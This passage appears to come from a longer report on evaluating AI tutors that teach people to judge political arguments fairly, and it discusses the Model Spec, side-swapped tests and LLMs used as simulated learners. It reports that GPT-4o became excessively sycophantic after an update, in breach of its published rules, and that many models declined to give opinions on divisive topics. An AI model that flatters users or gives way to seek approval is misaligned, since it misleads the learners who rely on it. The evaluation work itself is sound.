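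The new Model Spec also bears on how hard a tutor should push. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that criticises models for seeking "immediate approval" but also warns against models that decide for people what they really want. The model may offer information and a chance to reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what someone would conclude as their decision. On this approach, the tutor can show Ruth that she judged two similar letters differently and ask her why, but should not tell her that she would agree with Thompson if she thought about it properly. Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach the model what to do in hard cases. A dispute in which one side really does argue worse is one such case.

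A company's statement of how its models should behave is also weak evidence of how they do behave. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI admitted its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's published rules prohibited this. Anyone who builds a tutor on a general model should repeat the side-swapped tests after every update.

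### Why simulated learners are a poor substitute

Trials with people are slow, so developers like to test tutors on other language models that play the learner, as Shi and colleagues did. Developers might also want to give a simulated learner a political side, teach it about fallacies and measure its b′.

That would work only if simulated learners responded to motives as people do. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this by repeating four studies of political opinion, published between 2013 and 2016, with ten language models. In one of the original studies, people read about a 2007 energy law, and those told that they would have to justify their party loyalty moved closer to their party's position. In another, people who learned that the parties were far apart on oil drilling or immigration judged arguments about that issue in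 line with their party.

Pate and colleagues gave the models the same information and questions, without telling them to play a particular kind of person. They call these "base" models, though other researchers use that term for models that have had only their first stage of training. They then checked whether the situations that raised or lowered people's support for a policy had the same effect on the models' support. On their measure, 1 means the situations fall in the same order for both and 0 means no relation. No model scored close to 1 in any study. GPT-4o mini had both the best result, 0.53 in the energy study, and the worst, −0.26 in the study of oil drilling and immigration.

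Many models also declined to give an opinion. Only three of the ten answered often enough for a comparison in all four studies, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did not answer often enough in any of them. A simulated learner that declines to give opinions on divisive subjects is not much use for testing a tutor on those subjects.

In two of the studies, people also rated the arguments for and against the policy, and their opinions followed these ratings closely (0.79 and 0.90 on the same scale). The models' opinions followed their own ratings less closely in every case. So if a tutor in a fallacy lesson persuaded a simulated learner that an argument was weak, the learner's opinion might change less than a person's would, or in a different way.

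Pate and colleagues mostly used small or older models, and newer ones may imitate people better. In the one study where they gave some of the models a description of a person, such as their age and background, it did not help. But they cite other research in which models showed something like motivated reasoning after researchers gave them a political affiliation or a professional goal. A simulated learner's behaviour may therefore depend heavily on its instructions. If a developer tells the model to defend its side stubbornly, the result will reflect the developer's idea of a stubborn person, and real people may respond differently.

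Simulated learners are still useful for testing whether a tutor gives in, repeats itself or judges swapped letters differently, because these are behaviors of the tutor, but they cannot show whether the tutor makes people fairer.

### Learning from real learners

A more ambitious proposal is to reward the tutor for its effect on human learners. Their ratings at the end of a lesson are the easiest signal to collect, but a bad one, because people often prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Scores on a later test would be better, but they arrive weeks after the lesson, and one person's b′ on a test as short as the German one is too noisy to show which of the tutor's replies helped.

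A developer could instead compare a few complete versions of the tutor in randomised trials and keep the one whose learners have the best average scores. The choice should depend on d′ as well as b′, so that a tutor can't be chosen for teaching people to flag everything.
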